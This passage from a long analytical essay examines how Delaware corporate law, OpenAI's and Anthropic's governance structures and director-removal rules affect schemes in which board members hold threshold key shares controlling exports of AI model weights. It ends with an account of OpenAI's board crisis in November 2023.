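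Stockholders with nearly 30 percent of the company sued. Directors of an ordinary company who sell control of it must seek the best price reasonably available, but the Delaware courts had not yet decided whether a PBC's directors must do the same. Cook held that they need not, because a duty to pursue price alone would contradict their duty to balance. He left open whether courts should still review such sales more strictly than other decisions, because the safe harbour was enough to dismiss the case. The plaintiffs had conceded that the directors were independent and that there was no evidence of gross negligence. Their only complaint was that the committee should have searched harder for a better deal, which concerns just one of the three interests directors must balance. Cook compared a decision that no sensible person would approve to waste, where a company gets nothing in return for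 what it gives.

Directors would easily clear that bar whether they sent weights to an investor for $2 billion or turned the money down to keep the weights safe. This was a trial court's judgment, and another judge might answer the open question differently. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* observes that case law on PBC directors' duties remains scarce, although the form has spread to companies that make AI systems.

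The people whom the balancing is meant to help can't enforce it. Directors owe them no duty under section 365(b), and under section 367 only stockholders who together own at least 2 percent of the stock can sue over balancing. OpenAI's restructuring valued a 26 percent stake at about $130 billion, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), so a 2 percent stake would be worth about $10 billion. Once a company lists its shares on a national exchange, $2 million of stock is enough, so going public might do more for enforcement than any change in the directors' duties.

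Winning would still be hard because, under section 365(c), a failure to balance doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty if the director has no conflict of interest. An exculpation clause therefore rules out damages. A company can opt out of this rule in its charter, which would be an easy way for a developer to show that it takes its public benefit seriously.

Plaintiffs also need evidence. Cook pointed out that MPower's stockholders could have used their legal right to seek company records before suing, but had not. A log of key requests, with each keyholder's reasons, would be an obvious record for a stockholder to seek.

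### OpenAI's mission-only clause

OpenAI's PBC has a stricter rule for some decisions. On "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise", its directors must consider only the mission, not the financial interests of stockholders or any other interest. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, including through its safe development and distribution. OpenAI committed to include the rule in the PBC's charter, and the California Attorney General (2025) relied on this and other commitments in agreeing not to object to the company's restructuring in October 2025. Delaware's attorney general obtained the same commitment. The legal basis for the rule is section 141(a), which allows a charter to change how a board manages the company.

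Whether the clause covers the investor's request depends on how the request is labeled. Moving weights to a less secure building sounds like a security issue, but management could call it a commercial contract with a security component. The ordinary balancing would then apply to the contract, and the mission-only rule to the security component. Not For Private Gain criticizes the clause for not explicitly covering other decisions where money and mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

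There is one way to avoid the argument. The clause expressly covers all actions and decisions that members of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee take in that capacity. If OpenAI gave key shares to those members as members of the committee, every decision to use or withhold a share would presumably fall under the clause. (Nobody has proposed this.)

The mission-only rule doesn't settle the answer either. A director couldn't cite the $1.6 billion as a gain for stockholders, but could argue that the investor's computers would bring the technology to more people, and that this is the mission. Not For Private Gain cites signs of such reasoning in an OpenAI policy submission, which could be read to mean that the company advances its mission mainly by making useful AI tools. The coalition prefers the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that the company has promised to follow and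 that emphasizes long-term safety. On that reading, a director would need a strong reason to accept the extra risk of theft.

On paper, these directors probably face more legal risk than those on the other three boards. The PBC safe harbour covers decisions that involve balancing, which the mission-only clause forbids. A director who weighed profit in a security decision might therefore fall outside the safe harbour, and one who did so knowingly might also fall outside the exculpation clause. It is unclear whether the 2 percent minimum applies, since it covers suits to enforce balancing. No court has ruled on these questions.

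It is harder to find someone who would sue. The nonprofit owns enough stock to do so, but most of the same people sit on both boards, so they would be suing themselves. California's attorney general can take disputes under the agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. But the parties to it are the attorney general and the nonprofit, and it sets no penalty for a breach. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of events such as a change of control or a change to the PBC's mission. Copying weights to an investor isn't on that list, so the attorney general might learn of it only long afterward, at one of the quarterly meetings that the company's senior staff have agreed to attend on request.

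### A nonprofit board

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit owe their duties to the organisation, its mission and the public it is meant to benefit. They too must act with care and loyalty, but the nonprofit has no stockholders. They can consider money, because the nonprofit spends its earnings on charity. Its 26 percent of the stockholders' $1.6 billion would be about $0.4 billion, a tenth of the expected harm to everyone else. On these numbers, the directors should refuse.

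The stake might matter more with real, less certain numbers. Not For Private Gain points out that the nonprofit will also receive extra stock if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and warns that this could bias the Safety and Security Committee's decisions about releasing models. The same incentive would apply to a committee member who holds a key share.

In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The attorney general's department describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Anyone who disagrees with the board would have to persuade the attorney general to act. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could intervene if the committee failed to halt a dangerous release for commercial reasons, and the same reasoning should apply to a keyholder who released weights for commercial reasons. Exculpation clauses would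 matter less here, since an attorney general would normally want to stop a transfer rather than collect damages from a director.

Attorneys general have discretion, though, and other work to do. Delaware's review of the restructuring took more than a year. The preamble to California's agreement states that OpenAI brings the state thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year. Including this is not improper, but it is one more thing for an attorney general to weigh before suing the company. Attorneys general will probably supervise a nonprofit's keyholders through meetings and letters, and sue only after something has gone badly wrong.

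These rules seldom force a director to refuse, and they seldom punish one for approving. In all four cases, the law allows a board to protect the weights but puts little pressure on it to do so.

### Losing the vote and keeping the share

By law, the board acts as a body. Under section 141(b), a majority of the seats makes a quorum, and a majority of the directors present decides, unless the charter or bylaws (the company's internal rules) require more. On a seven-seat board, four directors can meet and three of them can approve the investor's request.

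A single director does not have this power. The Delaware Court of Chancery applied that rule to Farley, the last remaining director on Applied Energetics' three-seat board. He had issued himself 25 million shares and granted himself a salary of $150,000 a year, and the court held that he could not validly do either alone.

Key shares work by a different arithmetic. Any group of keyholders large enough to keep the rest from reaching the threshold is a blocking group. With n shares and a threshold of k, the smallest has n − k + 1 members. Suppose each of the seven directors holds one share:

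| Threshold | Smallest blocking group | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 5 | Three directors who lost a vote 4–3 can open the file anyway |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | When all seven vote, the shares and the votes agree |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | The board approves an export 4–3, and the three losers keep the file locked |
| 7 of 7 | 1 | The board approves 6–1, and the one loser keeps it locked |

Requiring more than four shares imposes a supermajority rule that the company's charter may not contain. If fewer than four are enough, a minority of directors has the physical ability to do something that only the board may authorise. Even a threshold of four doesn't exactly match the board's voting rules, because three directors at a thinly attended meeting can pass a valid resolution and still be one share short.

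If a director is outvoted 6–1 under the 7-of-7 scheme, the decision is the company's, and the device that stores her share presumably belongs to the company too. If she refuses to use it, she is obstructing the board with no authority except her own judgment.

How well she could defend herself depends on the company. At OpenAI's PBC, she might argue that the majority had weighed profit in a security decision, which the charter forbids, and that she was refusing to take part in a breach. At an ordinary PBC, she could point to the safe harbour, which protects a director's informed and disinterested decision and doesn't obviously require her to have voted with the majority. Her position would be weakest at an ordinary company, because the business judgment rule would favour the six colleagues who outvoted her. An exculpation clause might spare her from damages if she acted in good faith, but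 a judge might see deliberate defiance of the board as intentional misconduct, which no such clause can excuse.

Unless the charter said otherwise, the board could almost certainly order a director to return her key share by an ordinary majority vote. If the other keyholders can reach the threshold without her, they can rebuild the key and split it again among themselves, so the order matters only when she belongs to a group large enough to block them. If she ignored it, the company would have to go to court. A judge could fine or jail her for disobeying a court order but couldn't reconstruct a missing share, so in a 7-of-7 scheme a destroyed device would lock the file permanently.

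Going to court takes time. MPower's stockholders filed their complaint on 6 August 2025, the court refused two weeks later to speed the case up, and Cook dismissed it on 29 July 2026. Delaware judges can act much faster when they think a case is urgent, but whether the director has a key share still determines who bears the delay. If she has only an approval right and management ignores it, someone has to win an injunction before a copy of the weights leaves, whereas if she has an indispensable share, the weights stay where they are while the company tries to persuade a judge.

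This may be the most valuable thing a share gives a dissenting director, even one with a poor legal case. It is also a good reason to decide beforehand who may refuse. Otherwise, someone with no basis for a veto except possession of the device could freeze the company's main asset.

### Writing a veto into the charter

A Delaware company can make the veto lawful, most simply through a supermajority rule. Sections 141(b) and 102(b)(4) allow a charter to require more directors than usual to approve a particular action. If the charter requires five of seven directors to approve exporting weights, a 5-of-7 threshold enforces the company's own rule, and three directors who refuse are exercising a right. For one director to have a veto, the charter would have to require all seven votes. The wording of the statute seems to permit that, but every director would get the same veto, including the chief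 executive and anyone the investor had placed on the board.

Unequal votes are more selective because they can give one chosen director a veto. Section 141(d) lets a charter give one or more directors greater voting power than the others, apparently on particular matters as well as in general. Suppose a designated safety director has six votes on exports of weights and the other six directors have one each. A majority is seven of the 12 votes, so the other directors can't approve an export without the safety director, who in turn needs the support of at least one of them. With five votes, the safety director would lose the veto, because the other six directors would hold a majority of the 11 votes. With seven, the safety director could approve an export alone.

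The safety director loses this veto if the company adds an eighth director with one vote, because the seven colleagues then hold a majority of the 13 votes. The charter should therefore fix the size of the board, which the bylaws otherwise set. It should also fix the quorum, which the bylaws can otherwise reduce to a third. With a quorum that low, the six colleagues could meet without the safety director and approve the export.

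A charter could also provide that nobody may decrypt certain models for export unless a given number of named keyholders consent, each using his or her own judgment. Section 141(a) puts the board in charge "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the charter. It also lets the charter assign the board's powers to other people, so the keyholders wouldn't have to be directors. Section 102(b)(7) extends exculpation to anyone who exercises the board's powers under such a clause, which suggests that the legislature expected companies to use it. A keyholder clause would limit what directors can do, unlike OpenAI's mission-only clause, which also relies on Section 141(a) but limits what they may consider.

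Any of these clauses should also cover recalling a share, replacing a keyholder, lowering the threshold and splitting the key again. If exports take five votes but recalling a device takes four, a majority of four can collect the three dissenters' devices, give them to people who agree with the majority and open the file. A rule in the bylaws is weaker than one in the charter, since many boards can amend their own bylaws. A committee created by board resolution is weaker still, because the board can usually dissolve it by resolution too. Fan and Nguyen want the law to require a board-level safety committee at AI startups, which would at least stop a board from abolishing it.

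A director with a charter veto still owes the usual duties. One who blocked an export in order to help a rival company would breach the duty of loyalty, and the charter would be no defence. Stockholders could also remove the director, and a veto over exports does not limit that power.

### Contracts that tie the board's hands

Changing an existing company's charter ordinarily requires a stockholder vote, so a developer might instead promise by contract that no weights will leave without a particular director's consent. For two years the leading case on such promises was a dispute over Moelis & Company, an investment bank. In 2014 the company signed an agreement that gave its founder and chief executive, Ken Moelis, approval rights over many board decisions and influence over the membership of the board and its committees. A pension fund that owned stock sued in 2023.

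The Court of Chancery sided with the fund in February 2024. According to Justia's *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, the court found that the approval rights, the rule on committees and three of the provisions on board membership transferred the management of the company to Moelis, contrary to section 141(a). His right to nominate a number of directors survived. The court objected largely because the terms were in a contract and not in the company's certificate of incorporation, or charter. Akin's *Delaware Chancery's Moelis II Decision Provides Cautionary Tale for Boards and Activists* says a company can impose such constraints on a board's judgment only by amending that certificate. Under this ruling, a contract giving a director a veto over exports would have been in serious doubt.

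The legislature then added section 122(18) to the statute, effective August 2024, to permit agreements of this kind. On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the fund had sued too late. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery on Significant Governance Case* (Stark, 2026) explains the court's reasoning. An act is void if a company could never lawfully do it, and only voidable if the company could have done it properly. Moelis & Company could have put the same terms in its charter, so the agreement was at most voidable. The fund therefore had about three years to challenge it, but waited nearly nine.

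The Supreme Court didn't decide whether the terms had violated section 141(a). Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026) adds that the court left room for later challenges to how a company applies such terms in a particular case. A keyholding contract that nobody had questioned for five years might therefore still be challenged when a director used it to block an export. The litigation is more encouraging for a charter clause, since both courts treated the charter as a proper place for limits on a board.

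Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code now lets a company agree with a current or prospective stockholder not to take a specified action without the consent of one or more people, who may include current or future directors. OpenAI's nonprofit owns stock in the PBC, so the two could agree that no model weights leave the company without the consent of the chair of the Safety and Security Committee. The section's wording seems clearly to allow this, though the point is untested.

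The section doesn't cover a contract with somebody who has no stock and no plans to buy any, such as a director acting purely as a keyholder or an outside organisation that stores a share. Appointing the keyholder as the company's agent doesn't solve this, because section 122(5) makes such appointments subject to section 141(a). A contract with such a keyholder would again raise the question that the Supreme Court left unanswered. The Court of Chancery's view of that question no longer binds Moelis & Company, but another judge could still find it persuasive. It is safer to make the agreement with a stockholder and name the keyholder in it.

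A contract also protects the weights only as long as the stockholder wants it to, because the stockholder and the company can ordinarily agree to cancel it. It isn't clear that the named director could object. Most large stockholders in AI developers are investors who want the models to earn money.

The same section can work against the keyholders, because it also lets a company promise a stockholder that the company, or particular directors, will take a specified action. The investor in the example could invest only on the condition that the company promise to deliver the weights to its data centre, and then sue if the directors withheld their key shares. Not For Private Gain notes that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property once excluded artificial general intelligence and no longer do, so an investor could plausibly have a contractual interest in a developer's most advanced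 technology. The directors would still owe their fiduciary duties, but a court that found the contract valid could make the company pay for breaking it.

A carefully drafted charter clause could prevent this. A contract under section 122(18) is unenforceable to the extent that it contradicts the charter, but it doesn't do so merely because the charter gives the board, or any director, the power to take the action in question. An investor's contract might therefore override a clause saying that keyholders "may approve" exports of weights, but it should not override one saying that no weights may leave without the keyholders' consent.

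## Who can replace the directors, and how quickly?

A charter clause can require the keyholders' consent before any weights leave the company, but it doesn't prevent the keyholders from being replaced. If each key share passes to whoever next fills the board seat, an executive or investor who can't persuade the directors can try to replace them. The clause then protects the weights only for as long as it takes to change the board.

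The number of directors that a controller (someone with enough votes to choose the board) must replace depends on the threshold. With a 4-of-7 threshold, four friendly directors, a majority of the board, can open the file. With a 5-of-7 threshold, the controller needs five.

### Removal, written consents and empty seats

Under section 141(k) of Delaware's corporation statute, the holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote on directors can remove any or all of them, with or without cause. "Cause" means something like fraud or serious neglect, and a good-faith refusal to use a key share would almost certainly not qualify. But at a company with an ordinary board, the stockholders can still remove a director for refusing.

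Stockholders can also remove directors without a meeting. Section 228 lets them act by written consent if the signers hold as many votes as they would need at a meeting where everyone voted. Nobody has to warn the directors beforehand, and the other stockholders are entitled only to prompt notice afterwards. At a private company where one person has 51 percent of the votes, that person can remove the board by signing a consent. A charter can forbid written consents, as many listed companies' charters do. The controlling stockholder must then wait for the annual meeting, or for someone with the authority to call a special meeting on at least ten days' notice.

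Federal securities rules add a delay at listed companies. If a majority holder replaces directors by written consent and the other stockholders aren't asked for their votes, the company generally has to send them an information statement and wait 20 calendar days before the change takes effect. The other stockholders can't stop the change, but the outgoing directors still have their key shares during those 20 days, and reporters and regulators can read the statement.

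Under Section 223, the remaining directors can fill empty seats by majority vote, even if too few are left for a quorum, unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise. The rule helps a board that is losing members one at a time. If five of seven directors oppose an export and one of the five resigns under pressure, the other four are a majority of the six who remain and can choose a successor who agrees with them. It helps much less against a controller, who can remove all seven and usually name their replacements in the same document.

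A company can slow a controller down with a staggered board. Section 141(d) allows up to three groups of directors, with one group up for election each year. Stockholders can remove a director on such a board only for cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. On a seven-seat board with groups of three, two and two, a controller who starts with no allies needs two annual meetings to win a majority. That takes about a year if the controller decides to act just before a meeting, and nearly two years if just after one.

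The usual way around a staggered board is to enlarge it. A controller who can add seats leaves the seven opponents in place and appoints eight allies. Fixing the board's size in the charter prevents this. Even without that rule, enlarging the board works less well against keyholders than against ordinary directors, because the eight new directors have votes but no key shares. To give them shares, the company would have to split the key again, which requires the old keyholders' cooperation or, failing that, a court order against them.

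Ousted directors can go to court too. Under section 225, the Court of Chancery decides quickly who validly holds office, and it often orders the people in charge to do nothing out of the ordinary in the meantime. Such an order would presumably bar them from exporting the weights. But the directors would need to show a defect in their removal, and a well-advised controller may avoid any.

Under section 141(k), if the charter lets a particular class of stock elect certain directors, only that class can remove them without cause. An AI developer can therefore sell most of its stock to investors without letting them choose the board.

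### Boards that elect themselves

A nonprofit such as the OpenAI Foundation has no stockholders, so its directors usually choose new directors themselves. Under typical bylaws, a majority of them can also remove a colleague, as OpenAI's nonprofit board did to Sam Altman in November 2023. Investors in a business that the nonprofit controls have no vote on either decision, however much they have invested. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, an article on OpenAI and Anthropic, Fried and Reiter call such directors "self-appointed mission guardians".

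Six members of an 11-member board of this kind can remove the other five and pick their successors, but an outsider would find it very hard to change the board. Nobody can vote the six out, whether they keep disagreeing with the chief executive or agree about everything. An attorney general could ask a court to remove directors for serious misconduct, but that would take a long time, and approving too many key requests might not qualify.

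### Six developers compared

The table covers six companies that develop frontier models. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, and SpaceX owns xAI, which makes the Grok models. OpenAI has two rows because it has two boards. The times are the shortest the law seems to allow, assuming everyone with the necessary votes agrees.

| Board | Who elects and removes directors | Votes behind that power | State | Shortest time to change a majority |
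|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's PBC | The OpenAI Foundation | A special class of stock, Class N | Delaware | A day |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its own directors | One vote each, 11 in all | Delaware | A day for a majority of the directors; outsiders have no route |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust for most seats; the founders for the rest | One Class T share; one Class F share with 50.1% of general votes | Delaware | A day for the trust; longer for anyone trying to end the trust |
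| Alphabet | Stockholders, in effect Larry Page and Sergey Brin | About 52% between them | Delaware | About three weeks |
| Meta | Stockholders, in effect Mark Zuckerberg | About 60% | Delaware | About three weeks |
| Microsoft | Stockholders | No single holder has much more than a tenth | Washington | Ten days on paper, months in practice |
| SpaceX | Stockholders, in effect Elon Musk | Shares with extra votes | Texas | About three weeks |

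The figure for Meta comes from Webull, an investing platform. Webull describes Musk's voting power at SpaceX only as "significant", but reports from before SpaceX bought xAI put it near 80 percent. The figure for Alphabet dates from 2025, but voting power like this usually changes by only a percentage point or so in a year.

### OpenAI

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint the PBC's directors, and the power to remove them. "Sole" applies only to appointing, so another stockholder might conceivably have a right to remove directors too, but only the Foundation could choose their replacements. The Foundation keeps these powers as long as it holds the Class N stock, and only its board can decide to give up that stock.

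Six of the Foundation's 11 directors could therefore replace the whole PBC board in a day, unless the PBC's charter forbids written consents. They are unlikely to want to, because nine of the 11 also sit on the PBC's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, and most of any six would be removing themselves. With this much overlap, the two boards can hardly disagree, so the Foundation's power over the PBC is not much of a check at present. If the PBC's directors used their key shares to approve a dangerous export, the two Foundation directors who aren't on the PBC's board would need four of the other nine to change their minds before they could replace it.

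Zico Kolter, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano sit only on the nonprofit's board. The agreement bars the committee's chair from the PBC's board and requires at least one other director to serve only on the nonprofit's within a year of the restructuring. Christiano joined on 9 September, about six weeks before that deadline. David Vélez and Robin Vince, the bankers who joined in July, don't count towards the requirement because they sit on both boards. Dina called their appointments the clearest sign so far in OpenAI's governance that a stock market listing was coming.

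Christiano would probably be the most reluctant keyholder of the three. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable. But he has one vote in 11, and if he refused a request, his colleagues could presumably remove him under their bylaws. The agreement would then seem to require another director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, but that director wouldn't have to share his views. Kolter is no more secure, because the agreement names him as chair at the time of the restructuring but doesn't promise him the job afterwards.

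The attorney general might not hear of such a change in advance. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a charter amendment that removes or materially reduces the rights of the Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Delaware's attorney general gets the same notice, except about a headquarters move. The notice requirement does not cover replacing directors of the PBC or the Foundation, or members of the Safety and Security Committee. Changing the committee's authority does require advance notice, but the agreement doesn't set a number of days. Six directors could therefore replace the committee's members immediately if they left its authority unchanged.

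The notice requirement is fairly strict for the events it does cover. The 21 days don't start until the attorney general has all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The agreement doesn't explicitly let the attorney general forbid the change, but it gives the attorney general three weeks to go to court.

OpenAI's planned share sale to the public will test these terms. The company confidentially filed its paperwork in June (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*), but in September it ruled out listing that year, according to *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (The National, 2026). *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by December the company was preparing to list in 2027, and that its president, Greg Brockman,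 had written a memo making revenue its "north star".

OpenAI can sell shares to the public without giving buyers a say over the board, because the Foundation must approve most new stock that could vote on directors and can insist that the public buys stock without that right. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation will keep its Class N powers after the listing, and that the Safety and Security Committee will keep its contractual rights. If the Foundation agreed to surrender control, the new stockholders could choose directors as little as three weeks after the Foundation sent a complete notice.

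### Anthropic

Anthropic's trust also depends on Class T stock, which the company created when it closed a funding round in 2023 and which only the trust can hold. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the stock's power to elect and remove directors grew in stages as time passed and the company raised money. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) presents this arrangement as the company's main addition to the ordinary PBC form.

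The present arrangement dates from the company's listing on Nasdaq. Anthropic (2026) priced the shares on 18 November, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that the sale has closed. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed for the listing, the trust generally elects and removes the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board's authorised seats. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors.

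The trust has five seats, one of them vacant. The four trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. If they decide by majority, three people could replace most of Anthropic's directors in a day. The short terms also make it easy for the other trustees to drop a lone dissenter by not re-electing that person.

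The trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. So the trustees couldn't order a director to use or withhold a key share, but they could replace a director whose decisions they disliked.

The majority is also a majority of authorised seats, which is not always a majority of sitting directors. In early October, by loops' count, the board had seven seats. Two belonged to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, and one to a director elected by investors. The trust had the other four, but one was vacant, so each side had three directors, and under the charter of the time the chief executive broke ties. In a 4-of-7 key-sharing scheme, the three trust-appointed directors could have kept a file closed despite the chief executive's casting vote, because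 a threshold has no rule for breaking ties.

The founders' share is unusually durable. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the company can't dilute it by issuing more stock. By Lichtenberg's figures, the founders own only about a tenth of the company, and they have pledged to give away most of that, but their votes don't depend on how much they own. If most of them can't agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's stock. It disappears once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share never expires.

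No single founder controls the company, and Amodei would need the support of three of the other six founders to direct the Class F share. Even with that support, the founders couldn't remove the trust's directors by an ordinary vote, because a different class of stock elects those directors.

Stockholders may be able to get rid of the trust. Fried and Reiter describe a "kill switch" that lets a supermajority of them end the trust and remove the directors it appointed. They think this makes Anthropic's arrangement safer for investors than OpenAI's. But loops couldn't find the switch in Anthropic's charter, which at the time allowed the conversion of Class T stock only with the trust's consent, and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

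The listing seems to have changed who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to do so if the employees join them. Anthropic has created a separate Class E stock for employees other than the founders. Its holders vote only on certain limited matters, presumably including this one. Public investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes, according to the filing.

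If Mowshowitz is right, the company's leaders and employees now largely control a device that Fried and Reiter defend as protection for investors. That is a problem for a scheme meant to prevent insider capture. If the trust's directors refused to open a model that the chief executive badly wanted, he could get around them only by persuading at least three other founders and a large part of the workforce. He could hardly do that in secret, and staff who shared the directors' worries could vote no. But employees who like him and have their savings in the company's stock might well vote yes.

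### Investors, executives and the boards that would last

At Meta and SpaceX, the controlling shareholder is also the chief executive. Zuckerberg or Musk can replace any director who refuses a request, and a staggered board wouldn't help much if the same person could change the charter. At best, directors with key shares would make him wait a few weeks and explain himself in a public document. That might deter a scandalous request, but a chief executive who only wanted to send the weights to a new data centre could accept the delay and disclosure. Directors who know they can lose their seats may also not refuse at all.

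Alphabet separates the two roles. Sundar Pichai runs the company, but Page and Brin have the votes, and neither has a majority alone. Its directors could refuse Pichai with some confidence if at least one founder backed them, but the two founders together could replace them. Alphabet's charter doesn't allow stockholders to act by written consent, so the founders would need a stockholder meeting, which is why the table lists about three weeks rather than a day.

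How easily directors can be replaced depends largely on which company they serve. Google DeepMind and xAI belong to larger groups, and a parent that owns all of a subsidiary's stock can usually replace the subsidiary's directors by signing a one-page document. The subsidiary has no public stockholders to notify. Key shares held by its board would therefore give almost no protection against the parent. A developer owned this way should give the key shares to directors of the parent company or to someone outside the group.

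Microsoft has no controlling stockholder. Its largest stockholders are fund managers with single-digit or low double-digit percentage stakes, and Washington law lets a listed company's stockholders act by written consent only if all of them sign. Replacing the board would therefore require a meeting and the support of thousands of investors, and such contests usually take months. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, can't remove directors, but he chairs the board, which nominates its own candidates, and they normally win. A director who refused a request would probably keep the seat until the next annual election and might then not be renominated.

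At Anthropic, directors appointed by the trust could keep their seats if the chief executive alone, or public investors, tried to remove them. They could lose their seats if the founders and employees acted together against them, or if four or five trustees changed their minds.

On paper, the OpenAI Foundation's board would hold out longest. Altman has one vote in 11, Microsoft and the other investors have none, and a listing wouldn't give public shareholders a vote on the Foundation's seats, so six determined directors could refuse to leave for years. Outsiders had no vote on the nonprofit's board in 2023 either, when it dismissed Altman on 17 November. Four days later he was returning as chief executive, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

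## What happened to OpenAI's board in November 2023?

Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI's business over five years without getting a seat on the nonprofit's board, so it had no vote on Altman's dismissal. Most of the directors who dismissed him still gave up their seats by agreement within days. *Musk v. Altman* has since produced much sworn evidence about how that happened.

### From nine directors to six

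The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Reid Hoffman, a venture investor, stepped down in March to avoid conflicts with his firm's investments, as Fan and Nguyen recount. Shivon Zilis left early in the year, when Musk was preparing to start a rival company. Will Hurd, a former congressman, left mid-year to run for president.

Three of the six remaining directors worked for OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

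These departures made the dismissal possible. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, his sworn pretrial testimony from October 2025, Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had thought it unfeasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Sutskever and the three outside directors held four of the six remaining votes, so losing one would have meant a tie. On the earlier board of nine, they would have needed a fifth vote.

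The directors had spent months trying to fill the empty seats. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, went through evidence that the court unsealed before the trial. He reports that the board considered four AI safety specialists: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman dragged his feet, generally proposed people with a background in commercial startups, and did a lot to cause the resulting deadlock. If she is right, the delay cost him his job. Two more directors friendly to him would have left his four opponents with only half the votes on a board of eight. (Christiano did eventually join, but not until September 2026.)

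By Toner's account, Altman had also tried to get D'Angelo off the board. He emailed the directors in April 2023 to say that D'Angelo had too great a conflict of interest, because Quora's product Poe gives users access to several companies' AI models. But the directors had already agreed that only close involvement with a company training its own frontier models should disqualify someone, and Quora trained none. Brockman then gave a different reason, that having a customer on the board made communication inside the company difficult. Toner concluded that the two were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had started to take oversight seriously. However, Fan and Nguyen also regard Poe as a conflict, so the complaint had some basis.

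Toner's seat came into question in October, when she published an article that criticised OpenAI. Sutskever remembered it as praising Anthropic, and he thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He had told Altman at least once that he supported removing her. In November, he and Toner both voted to remove Altman.

### The memo and the vote

The outside directors asked Sutskever, probably through D'Angelo, for screenshots to support his complaints about Altman. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He used a disappearing email and sent it only to the three outside directors, because he believed Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he heard about them. A second memo criticised Brockman.

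Most or all of the screenshots in the main memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever didn't check her claims with the other people he named, and couldn't recall the directors discussing whether to interview them. He testified that the process "was rushed" because the board was inexperienced, and that he had since learned how much firsthand knowledge matters.

*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed a document on Thursday 16 November that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. The board announced the decision the next day. Its statement (OpenAI, 2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board in doing its job, but gave no examples. It also said that Brockman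 would step down as chairman but stay on as president, and that the board expected a seamless transition.

Brockman quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. Microsoft had about a minute's warning. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, testified that somebody on the board should have called him first, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. He described the board's handling of the firing as "amateur city" (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*).

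### The weekend

By Saturday, the press was reporting that the board wanted Altman and Brockman back because of pressure from investors and employees. According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley testified that the directors were hearing of calls in which Altman and Brockman told employees there had been "an evil coup". OpenAI's executives also told the directors in a meeting that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that would be true, but that these weren't among them.

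That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Anthropic had proposed merging with OpenAI and taking over its leadership, though he didn't know which side had contacted the other first. Toner told her fellow directors about the proposal, and they then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei. The Amodeis were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever opposed the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all.

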